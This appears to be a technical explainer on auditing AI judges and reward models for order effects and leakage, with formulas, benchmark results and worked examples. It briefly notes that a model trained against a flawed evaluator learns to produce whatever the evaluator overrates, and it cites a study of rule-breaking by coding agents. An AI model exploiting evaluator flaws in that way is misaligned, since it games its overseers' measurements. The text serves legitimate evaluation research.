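# Checking AI judges and reward models for order effects and data leakage

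## What learned evaluators are and how their accuracy is measured

A learned evaluator is a trained model that grades the output of other models. It takes a question and one or more answers, and returns a score, a ranking or the name of the better answer. Developers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use learned evaluators because most chatbot requests have no answer key. A short program can check a sum but not whether a travel post is engaging, and human graders are slow and expensive.

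Learned evaluators have two main designs. A scalar reward model reads one prompt and one answer and returns a number. An LLM judge is a language model that reads the material with grading instructions and writes its verdict in text. An overall accuracy figure can hide problems with both. An LLM judge may change its verdict when the same two answers appear in the opposite order, which is called an order effect. With either design, part of the test score may also come from training data tied to the test, which is called leakage.

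### Scalar reward models

To build a scalar reward model, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small output layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. They have no correct numbers to train it on, but people can say fairly reliably which of two answers they prefer. The training data therefore consist of prompts, each with an answer that a labeller chose and one that the labeller rejected.

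The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into scores. As Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, every item has a hidden strength p, and item i beats item j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to a score r gives the usual form:

P(i beats j) = sigmoid(rᵢ − rⱼ), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

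Training then adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the quantity to minimise is:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the model scores the chosen answer 1.5 and the rejected answer 0.5, the difference is 1, so the formula gives the labeller's choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31, so the pair changes the model's weights more. If the chosen answer scores 3 points higher than the rejected one, the probability is 0.95 and the loss is only 0.05, so the pair changes the weights very little.

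The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both leaves the result unchanged, so a score of 1.5 means nothing by itself, and training does not guarantee that scores for different prompts are comparable. Pairs matter only during training. The finished model scores each answer separately, so the order of two answers cannot affect their scores.

### LLM judges

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tried three kinds of judging prompt. The first shows the judge a question and two answers, labelled A and B, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. The second asks the judge to score a single answer. The third also includes a reference solution, which helps with mathematics.

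A general-purpose model can be made into a judge with just a prompt. Some developers train a model on human preferences or on a stronger judge's verdicts, and others have several models debate before a verdict. When an LLM judge supplies the reward during training, researchers call it a generative reward model. Its text must then be converted into a number. *RRC* (2026) describes one common method, which uses the probability that the model assigns to the word naming the preferred answer.

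*From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) classifies judging by how many answers the judge sees at once. Pointwise judging covers one answer, pairwise two, and listwise more than two. Scalar reward models are pointwise, but an LLM judge can work in any of the three ways.

According to *RewardAnything* (2025), the number of evaluator calls grows in proportion to the number of answers for pointwise scoring and with its square for pairwise comparison, while listwise scoring needs only one call. Ten answers would therefore take 10 calls, 45 calls (90 if each pair is run in both orders) or one call, respectively. Zheng and colleagues warned that single-answer grading may miss small differences between two answers, and that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. The drawback of pairwise and listwise scoring is that the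 answers must be shown in some order.

### Where evaluators are used

Training is the oldest of the main uses of learned evaluators. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model being trained writes answers, the evaluator scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A newer variant gives an LLM judge a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the specific prompt. The reward is the weighted sum of the judge's scores on those criteria, according to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026).

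Evaluators also produce leaderboards. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 marked each model's answers out of ten, and the average became the model's published score. The last main use comes after training, when a model writes several answers to one question and the evaluator picks the best. This is called best-of-N sampling.

A systematic error in an evaluator gives one user a worse answer in best-of-N sampling and can put models in the wrong order on a leaderboard. It may do more harm in training, because the model learns to produce whatever the evaluator overrates.

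### Benchmarks for evaluators

Researchers test an evaluator on a set of items, each a prompt with answers whose relative quality is already known. Accuracy is the share of items on which the evaluator ranks the right answer first. What that score means depends on how the right answer was chosen, and the four benchmarks that appear most often in this field choose it differently.

MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions, ranging from creative writing to mathematics. Zheng and colleagues built it to test chatbots, but they also collected about 3,000 votes from 58 expert labellers, mostly graduate students, on answers by six models. Researchers can therefore use it to test AI judges too, by comparing the judges' preferences with the human votes.

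RewardBench has close to 3,000 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) labeled the answers based on how they assembled each pair, with human verification. The pairs include correct code and code with a bug, a refusal and a harmful reply, and answers from a strong and a weak chatbot. A scalar reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if it scores the chosen one higher, so random guessing yields 50% accuracy.

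To build *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer hard questions with known solutions several times each, and kept the questions it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. Each of the 350 pairs contains one correct and one incorrect answer. The labels are factual, and because the same model wrote both answers, style offers little clue to which is correct. Each judge evaluates every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as wrong.

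*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) raises the number of answers to four, one of them right, which lowers the accuracy expected from guessing to 25%. A section on questions with several valid answers has its own scoring rule. Malik and colleagues labelled the benchmark's 1,865 items by several methods. Programs checked whether answers obeyed precise instructions, and people verified every mathematics item by hand. For factual accuracy, two LLMs had to agree on the label, so that part of the benchmark measures agreement with other LLM judges. Malik and colleagues tested LLM judges by having them rate answers singly and by having them choose among all four, and reported whichever method worked better for each model. The order of the answers can affect only the second method, so two scores in the same results table may be subject to different errors.

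Scores on these tests become outdated quickly. Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that many strong models, including GPT-4o, did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench. In spring 2026, Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges on it under a different protocol for *Reliability without Validity* and measured 67% for GPT-4o and 96% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Accuracy has a lower ceiling when the labels record human taste. On MT-Bench, two human experts agreed with each other on only 81% of the pairs where both named a winner. In *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 21 LLM judges agreed on the better answer in 74% of comparisons, but agreed 88% of the time on narrower questions, such as which answer was more specific. Much of the disagreement seems to be about what matters most in an answer, so a judge that disagrees with a preference label hasn't necessarily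 made a mistake.

High accuracy helps but does not guarantee that a reward model will be useful. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on best-of-N sampling with 16 answers per question and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers. The relationship was much weaker in reinforcement learning. Reward models with scores from about 50 to 68 trained almost equally good models, and some top scorers did badly because they were built on a different base model from the one being trained. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise reports that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not be the best one to train with.

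### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the evaluator's verdict matches the reference label. On a benchmark with one right answer per item, it is the same as accuracy. It is easy to misread because it depends on how much agreement guessing would produce. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 66% of first-turn MT-Bench votes when ties counted and 85% when they didn't, with the same judge and questions. Random judges would agree 33% of the time with three possible verdicts and 50% with two.

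Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own overall habits but assigned labels to items at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Take an invented case in which a judge and a human each label 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable:

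| | Human: acceptable | Human: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: acceptable | 86 | 6 | 92 |
| Judge: unacceptable | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 86 + 4 = 90 answers, so raw agreement is 0.90. By chance, both would label an answer "acceptable" with probability 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828 and "unacceptable" with probability 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008, for a total of 0.836. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836), or about 0.39. A judge that labeled every answer acceptable would also reach a raw agreement of 0.90, but its kappa would be zero.

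*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a real case of the same gap, with raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. Kappa can also be misleadingly low when one label is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, found kappas around zero for judges that agreed with humans on nearly every item. Some types of violation hardly ever occurred, so chance agreement was close to 1, and a few disagreements were enough to bring observed agreement down to that level.

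Raw agreement and kappa are comparable only if they are calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues report a raw agreement of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on MT-Bench, and attribute the gap to chance agreement. But if chance agreement is one third, as they assume, a raw agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Much of the remaining gap is probably because their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie.

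### Two different kinds of error

Neither accuracy nor kappa shows why an evaluator is right or wrong. For example, RewardBench's data list the chosen answer first in every pair, so a pairwise judge that always picks the first answer would score 100% if the test kept that order. Norman and colleagues randomised the positions, which would lower this judge's score to about 50%. That score is fairer, but a judge that guessed at random would get about the same.

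An order effect, also called position bias, is a fault in which the order of two answers changes which one an evaluator picks. Order has no bearing on which answer is better, so a sound judge should pick the same one either way. If its pick changes when the answers are swapped, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, whichever answer is better. The check therefore needs no correct labels, and anyone who can run the judge can do it on any pair of answers, including pairs that no human has graded.

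Leakage, also called contamination, occurs when something in an evaluator's training data raises its score on a particular test without raising the ability that the test is supposed to measure. It can also occur through a model that the evaluator grades, for example one trained on the evaluator's own text. A single verdict can't reveal leakage, because a correct verdict recalled from training looks the same as one reached by comparing the answers. Swapping the order of the answers won't reveal it either, because an evaluator that learned the right answer in training can pick it in both positions.

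An order effect is therefore a property of the judge, though its size can vary with the material, but a judge can only be called contaminated with respect to a particular test. For example, a reward model trained on pairs that also appear in RewardBench has a compromised score on that benchmark, but the same model can be uncontaminated on questions written after its training ended.

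## How the swap test separates order effects from noise

In a swap test, a researcher shows the judge the same two answers twice, reversing their order the second time and leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. If a different answer wins, the order may be responsible. But many language models give different outputs when they receive the same prompt twice, so some verdicts would have changed even without the swap.

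A judge may give different verdicts when it sees the same prompt twice, so an order effect has to be defined in terms of probabilities. For two answers X and Y, let q₁ be the probability that the judge picks X when X comes first, and q₂ the probability that it picks X when X comes second. The judge has an order effect on this pair if q₁ and q₂ differ. If the judge always repeats its verdict, both probabilities are 0 or 1, and one call in each order is enough to tell whether they differ. Otherwise, those two calls are only a small sample for estimating q₁ and q₂.

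### The possible outcomes of a swapped pair

An LLM judge usually names a slot, such as A or B, so the researcher has to match each verdict to the answer in that slot. A judge that outputs "A" in both orders has chosen a different answer each time.

If the judge can also declare a tie, there are five possible outcomes. The table follows the scheme in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a study in which four LLM judges compared summaries of news articles.

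| Outcome | Verdicts in the two orders | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | The same answer both times | C |
| Primacy | The first slot both times | F |
| Recency | The second slot both times | S |
| Stable tie | A tie both times | T |
| One-sided tie | A tie in one order, a winner in the other | U |

For N pairs, the main statistics are:

flip rate = (F + S) / N

primacy = F / N

recency = S / N

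coverage = C / N

first-slot share = verdicts for the first slot / all verdicts

Research papers differ on whether to count one-sided ties as disagreement. Zarei and colleagues report both the flip rate and a broader "total order disagreement", (F + S + U) / N, which includes one-sided ties. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, use the broader measure, which they call "intra-pair instability". The two measures can differ widely. In one setup that Zarei and colleagues tested, GPT-5-mini had a flip rate of 12.8% and a total disagreement of 39.2%, because another 26.4% of pairs were one-sided ties.

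Stable ties cause a different problem because they count as consistent. A judge that called every pair a tie would have a flip rate of zero but also zero coverage. In another setup, GPT-4o-mini flipped on only 9.3% of pairs, but its coverage was just 8.9%. When it named a winner in both orders, it picked the same slot about as often as the same answer.

### What the first-slot share can hide

The first-slot share is the easiest of these statistics to collect, since it needs no matching of verdicts. It is also the least informative. Suppose a judge that cannot declare ties compares 200 pairs in both orders, which gives 400 verdicts:

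| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent winner | 120 | 120 |
| First slot twice | 60 | 40 |
| Second slot twice | 20 | 40 |
| Flip rate | 80 / 200 = 40% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| First-slot verdicts | 120 + 2 × 60 = 240 | 120 + 2 × 40 = 200 |
| First-slot share | 240 / 400 = 60% | 200 / 400 = 50% |

A consistent pair adds one verdict for each slot, because the winning answer is first in one order and second in the other. Judge 2 therefore has a first-slot share of 50%, the same as a perfect judge, although 40% of its verdicts depend on the order of the answers.

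The general relation takes two steps. Without ties, every pair is a consistent winner, a primacy flip or a recency flip, and these contribute one, two and zero first-slot verdicts out of two. So the share is primacy + coverage / 2. Since coverage is 1 − primacy − recency, this becomes:

first-slot share − 0.5 = (primacy − recency) / 2

The share therefore measures only the imbalance between the two kinds of flip. For Judge 1, the formula gives (0.30 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.10, which matches the table.

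Both cases occur in practice. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 had 52.25% primacy and 1.00% recency. The formula gives a first-slot share of 75.6%, which matches the share they measured, and a bias of that size is easy to see. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b had 11.33% primacy and 12.33% recency. It flipped on nearly a quarter of the pairs, but its first-slot share is 49.5%, which looks like no bias.

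### Subtracting the noise

A flip alone doesn't show an order effect, because random errors can also cause flips. Suppose a judge has no order effect but picks the worse answer with probability p on each call, independently of its other calls. In a swap test, it is right both times with probability (1 − p)² and wrong both times with probability p², and neither case is a flip. It is right once and wrong once with probability 2p(1 − p), which is a flip because the same slot wins twice. A judge that errs on 10% of calls will flip on 18% of pairs, and one that errs on 20% will flip on 32%.

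By the same calculation, the judge also gives different verdicts on a fraction 2p(1 − p) of pairs when it sees them twice in the same order. Repeats in a fixed order are therefore the natural baseline for the swap test. If a judge changes 18% of its verdicts after a swap and 18% on identical repeats, the test has detected only noise.

This works even if the judge is much less certain about some pairs than others. Using q₁ and q₂ from the definition above, and averaging the repeats over both orders, the rates for any one pair are:

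disagreement after a swap = q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

disagreement on repeats = q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)

difference = (q₁ − q₂)²

The excess is zero only if order makes no difference to the probabilities. Because the shift in probability is squared, even a large shift can add only a little to the flip rate. For example, a judge that picks X 60% of the time in the first slot and 40% of the time in the second disagrees with itself on 52% of swaps and 48% of repeats, so a 20-point shift adds just 4 points.

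Noise alone produces primacy and recency flips equally often, at a rate of p(1 − p) each, so a clear imbalance between them is evidence of an order effect even without repeats. Equal rates don't rule out an order effect, because a judge could favour the first slot on some questions and the second on others. In a forced choice, noise alone also cannot push the expected flip rate above 50%, the rate for a judge that guesses.

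That ceiling helps interpret older results that lack a noise baseline. Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, ran 20 judges in both orders and defined position bias as 1 minus consistency, which counts noise as an order effect. The judges were consistent on 49.2% of pairs on average, about what guessing would give. But Qwen1.5-32B was consistent on only 23.5%. Its flip rate of 76.5% is far too high for noise alone, so most of it must come from the order.

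Zarei and colleagues measured the baseline by sending identical prompts to each judge in three separate passes over 50 articles, with 300 swapped pairs per pass. The table below shows the results for forced choices with the summaries before the article. The last column is the flip rate minus the repeat rate.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on identical repeats | Flip rate after a swap | Excess, in points |
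|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.6% | 45.3–46.7% | 44–45 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 4.1% | 31.0–32.7% | 27–29 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.8% | 42.3–46.3% | 30–34 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 14.9% | 20.7–26.0% | 6–11 |

Noise explains almost none of GPT-4o-mini's flips and more than half of GPT-OSS-120b's. Test-retest reliability can't replace a swap test, because a judge like GPT-4o-mini can give almost the same verdicts when prompts are repeated and still flip on nearly half the pairs when the answers are swapped. Norman and colleagues also found stable but biased judges in their 21-judge study.

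The repeats need to use exactly the same prompt, because a baseline from reworded prompts would mix noise with changes in the order effect itself. When Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether they offered a tie, GPT-4o-mini changed 24.4% of the verdicts on which it had named a winner both times, compared with 1.6% when the prompt stayed the same. With the article first, DeepSeek-V3.1's flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8% because the new prompt made the judge favour the first slot even more. Independent random changes would have lowered the rate to about 52%.

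### Fifty trials per question

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran many more repeats on a small set of questions. The study used 29 questions from 10 categories, such as coding, writing and ethics, each with one answer from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. The answers were close in quality on purpose, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times, with the order of the answers randomised across trials. They ran at a temperature of 1, the default. (Temperature is the setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words.)

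Yagubyan uses "flip rate" differently, to mean the share of the 50 trials that did not produce the most common verdict. The average was 13.6%, but the medians for the two judges were lower, at 4% and 6%. For each judge, 8 of the 29 questions exceeded 20%. One question reached 56%, which is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

This number can't be used directly as the noise baseline, because it counts minority verdicts, while a swap test counts disagreements between two calls. If 13.6% of the verdicts on a question are in the minority, two random trials would disagree 2 × 0.136 × 0.864 = 23.5% of the time. The more serious problem is that the order varied between trials, so the number mixes noise with any order effect. A judge that always picked the first slot, with no randomness, would split its votes evenly between the two answers and appear to be choosing at random.

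The study's evidence on position bias is also hard to interpret. GPT-4o-mini favoured "response A" on 21 of 29 questions (72%), which Yagubyan interprets as a preference for whichever answer came first. But the paper describes response A both as the answer presented first and as the answer written by GPT-4o-mini, and it cannot always be both, because the order was randomised. If response A is the one GPT-4o-mini wrote, the judge may have preferred its own answers, a possibility Yagubyan raises.

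Setting the temperature to 0, which should make a model's output nearly deterministic, lowered the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the rest to technical variation in the API, such as rounding differences when a server processes requests in batches. Order could be another cause. One question still had a rate of 50% at temperature 0, which is what a deterministic judge with an order effect would produce if the order was still random.

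The 50 trials can also be used to estimate how many calls it takes to settle a single verdict. One trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement by majority vote took 3 trials on average, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 less stable questions, 90% took 15 trials and 95% took more than 50. Majority voting removes only noise. If every trial uses the same order, more votes make the judge's order-dependent verdict more certain, so the trials need to be split evenly between the two orders.

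### The identical-answer control

A different check puts the same text in both slots. The quality difference is then zero, so if the judge can declare a tie, any other verdict is an error. Zheng and colleagues used this as a sanity check for MT-Bench, and Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) later turned it into a formal test in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*. They call a preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces in complete darkness.

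The control revealed a fault in how Llama-3.1-8B handled blank input. The judge picked a winner on all 40 calls in which both answers were empty and on all 40 in which both contained only spaces, but it declared a tie on all 40 calls with identical ordinary text. Pooling the three groups would give an error rate of 67% and wrongly suggest a general bias.

But passing the control is very weak evidence that a judge is free of order effects. The same Llama judge compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, in both orders, and picked the same slot both times on 58 of them. Qwen2.5-14B also tied on every identical pair of ordinary text, but picked the same slot both times on 32 of the 60 pairs with different wording. This is probably because recognising two copies of a text is much easier than recognising that two different texts are equally good.

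A judge can also pass the identical-answer control by declaring too many ties. Usami and colleagues tested this on 102 items from RewardBench 2 with two prompts, one neutral and one that told the judge to be stricter about naming a winner. Qwen2.5-32B made no errors on identical answers with either prompt, so the control showed no difference between them. But with the strict prompt, the share of verdicts that went to the benchmark's chosen answer fell from 82% to 59%, mostly because the number of ties rose from 1 to 67 out of 204. The strict prompt may also have introduced an order effect, since the judge picked the chosen answer 46% of the time in one order and 72% in the other, though the design could not rule out drift in the model service as the cause.

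Pairs that differ in wording but are provably equal would make a better control. Nobody can prove that two answers in ordinary prose are equally good, but it is sometimes possible for code. Usami and colleagues wrote 96 small programming tasks with limited sets of inputs, and ran every input to check that two different programs gave the same results. Three newer judges, including GPT-OSS-120b, declared a tie on all 96 pairs in both orders, and they still nearly always preferred a correct program to a faulty one. The programs were simple and the prompt told the judges to ignore style, so the result may not apply to judgements of writing.

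### Adding a position term to Bradley-Terry

The statistics so far count outcomes. A model of the judge can go further and estimate how strongly it favours a slot, separately from how good the answers are. The Bradley-Terry model needs only one more term. With sᵢ and sⱼ for the scores of the two answers, and answer i in the first slot:

logit P(i wins) = sᵢ − sⱼ + b, where logit P = ln(P / (1 − P))

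A positive b favours the first slot and a negative b favours the second, so the sign in front of b flips when answer i moves from the first slot to the second. If i is stronger by 1 point and b is 0.5, i wins 82% of the time from the first slot and 62% from the second.

Statisticians dealt with order effects in comparisons such as taste tests long before LLM judges existed. In 1977, Davidson and Beaver added a within-pair order effect to the Bradley-Terry model. In models of sports results, the same term measures home advantage.

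We cannot separate b from the quality difference using a single pair judged in only one order. A logit of 1.5 could mean a quality difference of 1 and a b of 0.5, or a quality difference of 1.5 and no order effect. Swapping the order gives a second equation. If the two logits are 1.5 and 0.5, the quality difference is half their sum, 1, and b is half their difference, 0.5.

A real swap test yields verdicts and not probabilities, but the outcome counts carry the same information. In this model the probability of a primacy flip is q₁(1 − q₂), and that of a recency flip is (1 − q₁)q₂. Dividing one by the other cancels the quality difference and leaves e^(2b), so:

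b = ½ ln(primacy / recency)

Judge 1 in the example above, with 60 primacy and 20 recency flips, has a b of about 0.55. Judge 2, with 40 of each, has a b of 0. The position term therefore has the same weakness as the first-slot share. It fits a single slot preference to all questions, so opposite preferences on different questions cancel out. Only repeats in a fixed order could show whether Judge 2's 80 flips were noise.

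*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes this term in a larger model that combines LLM verdicts with human labels. Each pair of answers has its own quality difference and tendency to produce ties. Each human rater has a table of typical errors, and each LLM judge has a slot preference β, which is half of b and is added in one order and subtracted in the other.

The program starts with 300 guesses for the judges' β values, drawn from a normal distribution around zero. For every new pair, it finds the quality difference and tie tendency that best fit the labels under each guess, then gives more weight to the guesses that fit the labels well. Occasionally it drops guesses with little weight and copies the better ones with small random changes. The estimate of β is the weighted average of the guesses.

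Zhang and colleagues first tried this on simulated data with known answers. The estimated β was 0.01 for a judge with no slot preference and 1.40 for a judge with a true β of 2.0. They call the recovery accurate, but while the model clearly distinguished the two judges, it underestimated the strong preference by 30%. The starting distribution may partly explain this, since it gives low probability to values as large as 2.

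They then applied the model to three real judges on SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings. The last column below shows the results of applying the simple formula to their published flip counts.

| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | b from BayesJudge (2β) | b from flip counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.14 | −1.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
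| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −4.70 | −3.34 |

All three judges lean towards the second slot. The simple formula and the full model agree almost exactly for GPT-4o-mini. They differ for Claude-Haiku-4.5, where the formula depends on a single primacy flip, so only the direction of its lean is certain. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's split of 38 to 68 suggests that position does affect it, because a judge with no slot preference would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues instead describe it as effectively unaffected by position because the uncertainty range for its β includes zero.

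The flip counts are probably enough for a simple audit. BayesJudge is more useful when a project also has conflicting human labels and needs a probability for each verdict. It does not model other influences, such as length, and it assumes that each judge behaves the same way throughout.

### How many pairs are enough

The number of pairs needed depends on what one wants to estimate. For a flip rate near 40%, 200 pairs give a 95% margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points takes about 370 pairs, and 3 points takes about 1,000. These figures hold only if the pairs are independent. Zarei and colleagues took six pairs from each article, and pairs from the same article are likely to resemble each other, so their 300 pairs carry less information than 300 unrelated ones.

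Measuring the excess over noise takes more data because both rates are uncertain. For GPT-OSS-120b, an excess of about 8 points from one pass of 300 pairs would have a margin of error of at least 5 points. That would be enough to suggest an order effect but not to determine its size.

The precision of an estimate of b depends on the number of flips, because consistent pairs drop out of the formula. Judge 1 flipped on 80 of the 200 pairs, which gives an estimate of 0.55 with a margin of 0.25. If it had flipped on only 20 pairs, in the same three-to-one ratio, the margin would double and the low end of the range would be close to zero. A better judge flips less often, so measuring its slot preference takes more pairs.

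When a control finds no errors, a rough upper limit on the true error rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. Usami and colleagues found no errors on 102 identical pairs, so the true rate could be as high as 2.9%. For 485 pairs the limit was 0.6%, and for 40 pairs it would be about 7%.

Rerunning the test on the same pairs can make an estimate look more certain than it is. Feng and colleagues evaluated two judges ten times each on 650 questions with 15 pairs per question. The standard deviations of the judges' instability scores across runs were only about 0.15 and 0.26 percentage points. This shows that noise averages out over thousands of pairs, but not what the score would be on other questions. In Zarei and colleagues' data, for example, one GPT-OSS-120b run with ties allowed had a flip rate of 13.0% on a subset of 50 articles and 18.1% on all 200.

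A fixed number of calls is best used mostly on new pairs, each judged in both orders, with identical repeats on a subset to measure the noise. Repeating one pair many times makes sense only when that pair's verdict matters, for example when deciding whether to keep a flipped pair or count it as a tie.

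## How large order effects are and what they depend on

An order effect can occur whenever a judge reads several things in sequence and has to choose between them. Pairwise and listwise judges are therefore susceptible to order effects, while scalar reward models are not, because they read one answer at a time. An LLM judge that grades a single answer can also be susceptible, because its prompt often lists possible scores or criteria in a particular order.

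Flip rates on ordinary test sets range from about 2% to about 80%. Part of that range comes from differences between judges, and much of the rest comes from the material being judged and the layout of the prompt.

### Order inside a rubric

Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, treat scoring against a rubric as a multiple-choice question. A typical prompt describes what an answer must do to earn each score from 1 to 5, and the judge picks the description that fits best. The team gave six open-weight judges the same answers with the five descriptions in ten orders. These were the rotations of 1-2-3-4-5 and of 5-4-3-2-1, so each score appeared twice in each position. A judge that always gave an answer a 4 would therefore pick each position 20% of the time.

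Some judges were far from 20%. On SummEval, the collection of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last description 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first, picking it 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B stayed within about a point of 20% for both the first and last descriptions on all four datasets. Since every judge had the same prompt, the model must determine which end is favored. For five of the six judges, the effect was weakest on a scale with three or five options and stronger with two or nine.

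A second effect appears when one prompt asks for several scores, such as coherence, relevance and fluency. In 58 of 60 tests, the score for a criterion depended on its position in the list. The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval.

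To test whether the order of the score descriptions changes which answer wins, Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways. One ranking used each answer's average score over the ten balanced orders, and the other used its average over ten readings in the usual order from 1 to 5. The top answer differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, so best-of-N sampling would have returned a different answer for those prompts.

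That range probably overstates the order effect. Ten readings in the same order at temperature 0 give nearly the same whole number, so two good answers can easily tie. Averaging over different orders produces fractions, which break the ties. GPT-OSS-120B had almost no overall lean, yet its top answer still changed on 21% to 38% of prompts. Xu and colleagues attribute these changes to variation on individual items, which an average lean doesn't capture, but tie-breaking may also contribute.

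### From the first reports to fifteen judges

Researchers noticed order effects almost as soon as they began using LLM judges. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues found that most of the judges they tried favoured the first answer. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) showed that the order of the answers could change the ranking of the models being compared. The favoured position also varied by judge. GPT-4 tended to favour the first position and ChatGPT the second, according to *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024).

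*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large comparison, which covered 15 judges from the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families. The judges compared each model's answers with those of a fixed opponent on MT-Bench and on DevBench, a set of software development tasks. On MT-Bench, where the judges had to name a winner, GPT-4 and Claude-3.5-Sonnet were the most consistent, choosing the same answer in both orders on 82% of pairs. Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-1.0-pro did so on only 57%.

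Shi and colleagues also ran a sample of identical prompts three times each, which gives a rough baseline for noise. GPT-4's most common verdict made up 97% of its trials on average. With two options and three trials, that means two identical calls disagree about 6% of the time. By comparison, GPT-4 flipped its verdict on 18% of pairs when their order was swapped. For Claude-3-Haiku, these rates are 22% and 43%. Noise therefore explains about a third of GPT-4's flips and half of Claude-3-Haiku's.

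The results varied with the task. On DevBench, where the judges could also declare a tie, Claude-3-Haiku's consistency fell to 23% and it strongly favoured the second answer, while Llama-3.3-70B reached 89% consistency. Claude-3.5-Sonnet showed almost no preference for either position on MT-Bench but favoured the second answer on DevBench. The length of the prompt and of the answers had very little effect on consistency.

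Four of the judges also picked the best of three answers, with each answer appearing once in each position. GPT-4o chose the same winner in all three orders 68% of the time, compared with 76% for pairs. The three-way test is stricter, since a judge that guesses passes it only 11% of the time but passes the pairwise test half the time, so the lower figure doesn't mean that GPT-4o's order effect grew. GPT-3.5-Turbo's drop from 70% to 34% is more likely to reflect a larger order effect. The effect also depends on how the judge produces the list. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found the most position bias when the judge wrote out the whole list directly.

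### Twenty-one judges under one protocol

Norman and colleagues provide the broadest recent measurements, from March and April 2026. They ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in both orders at temperature 0. For 17 of these judges, they also ran every pair in both orders three to five times on MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The median flip rate was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. The table shows results for nine of the judges.

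| Judge | Reported bias, MT-Bench | Flip rate, MT-Bench | Flip rate, JudgeBench | Accuracy, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 | 3.5% | 2.0% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.015 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.020 | 18.1% | 15.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 81.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 | 12.2% | 21.9% | 80.4% |
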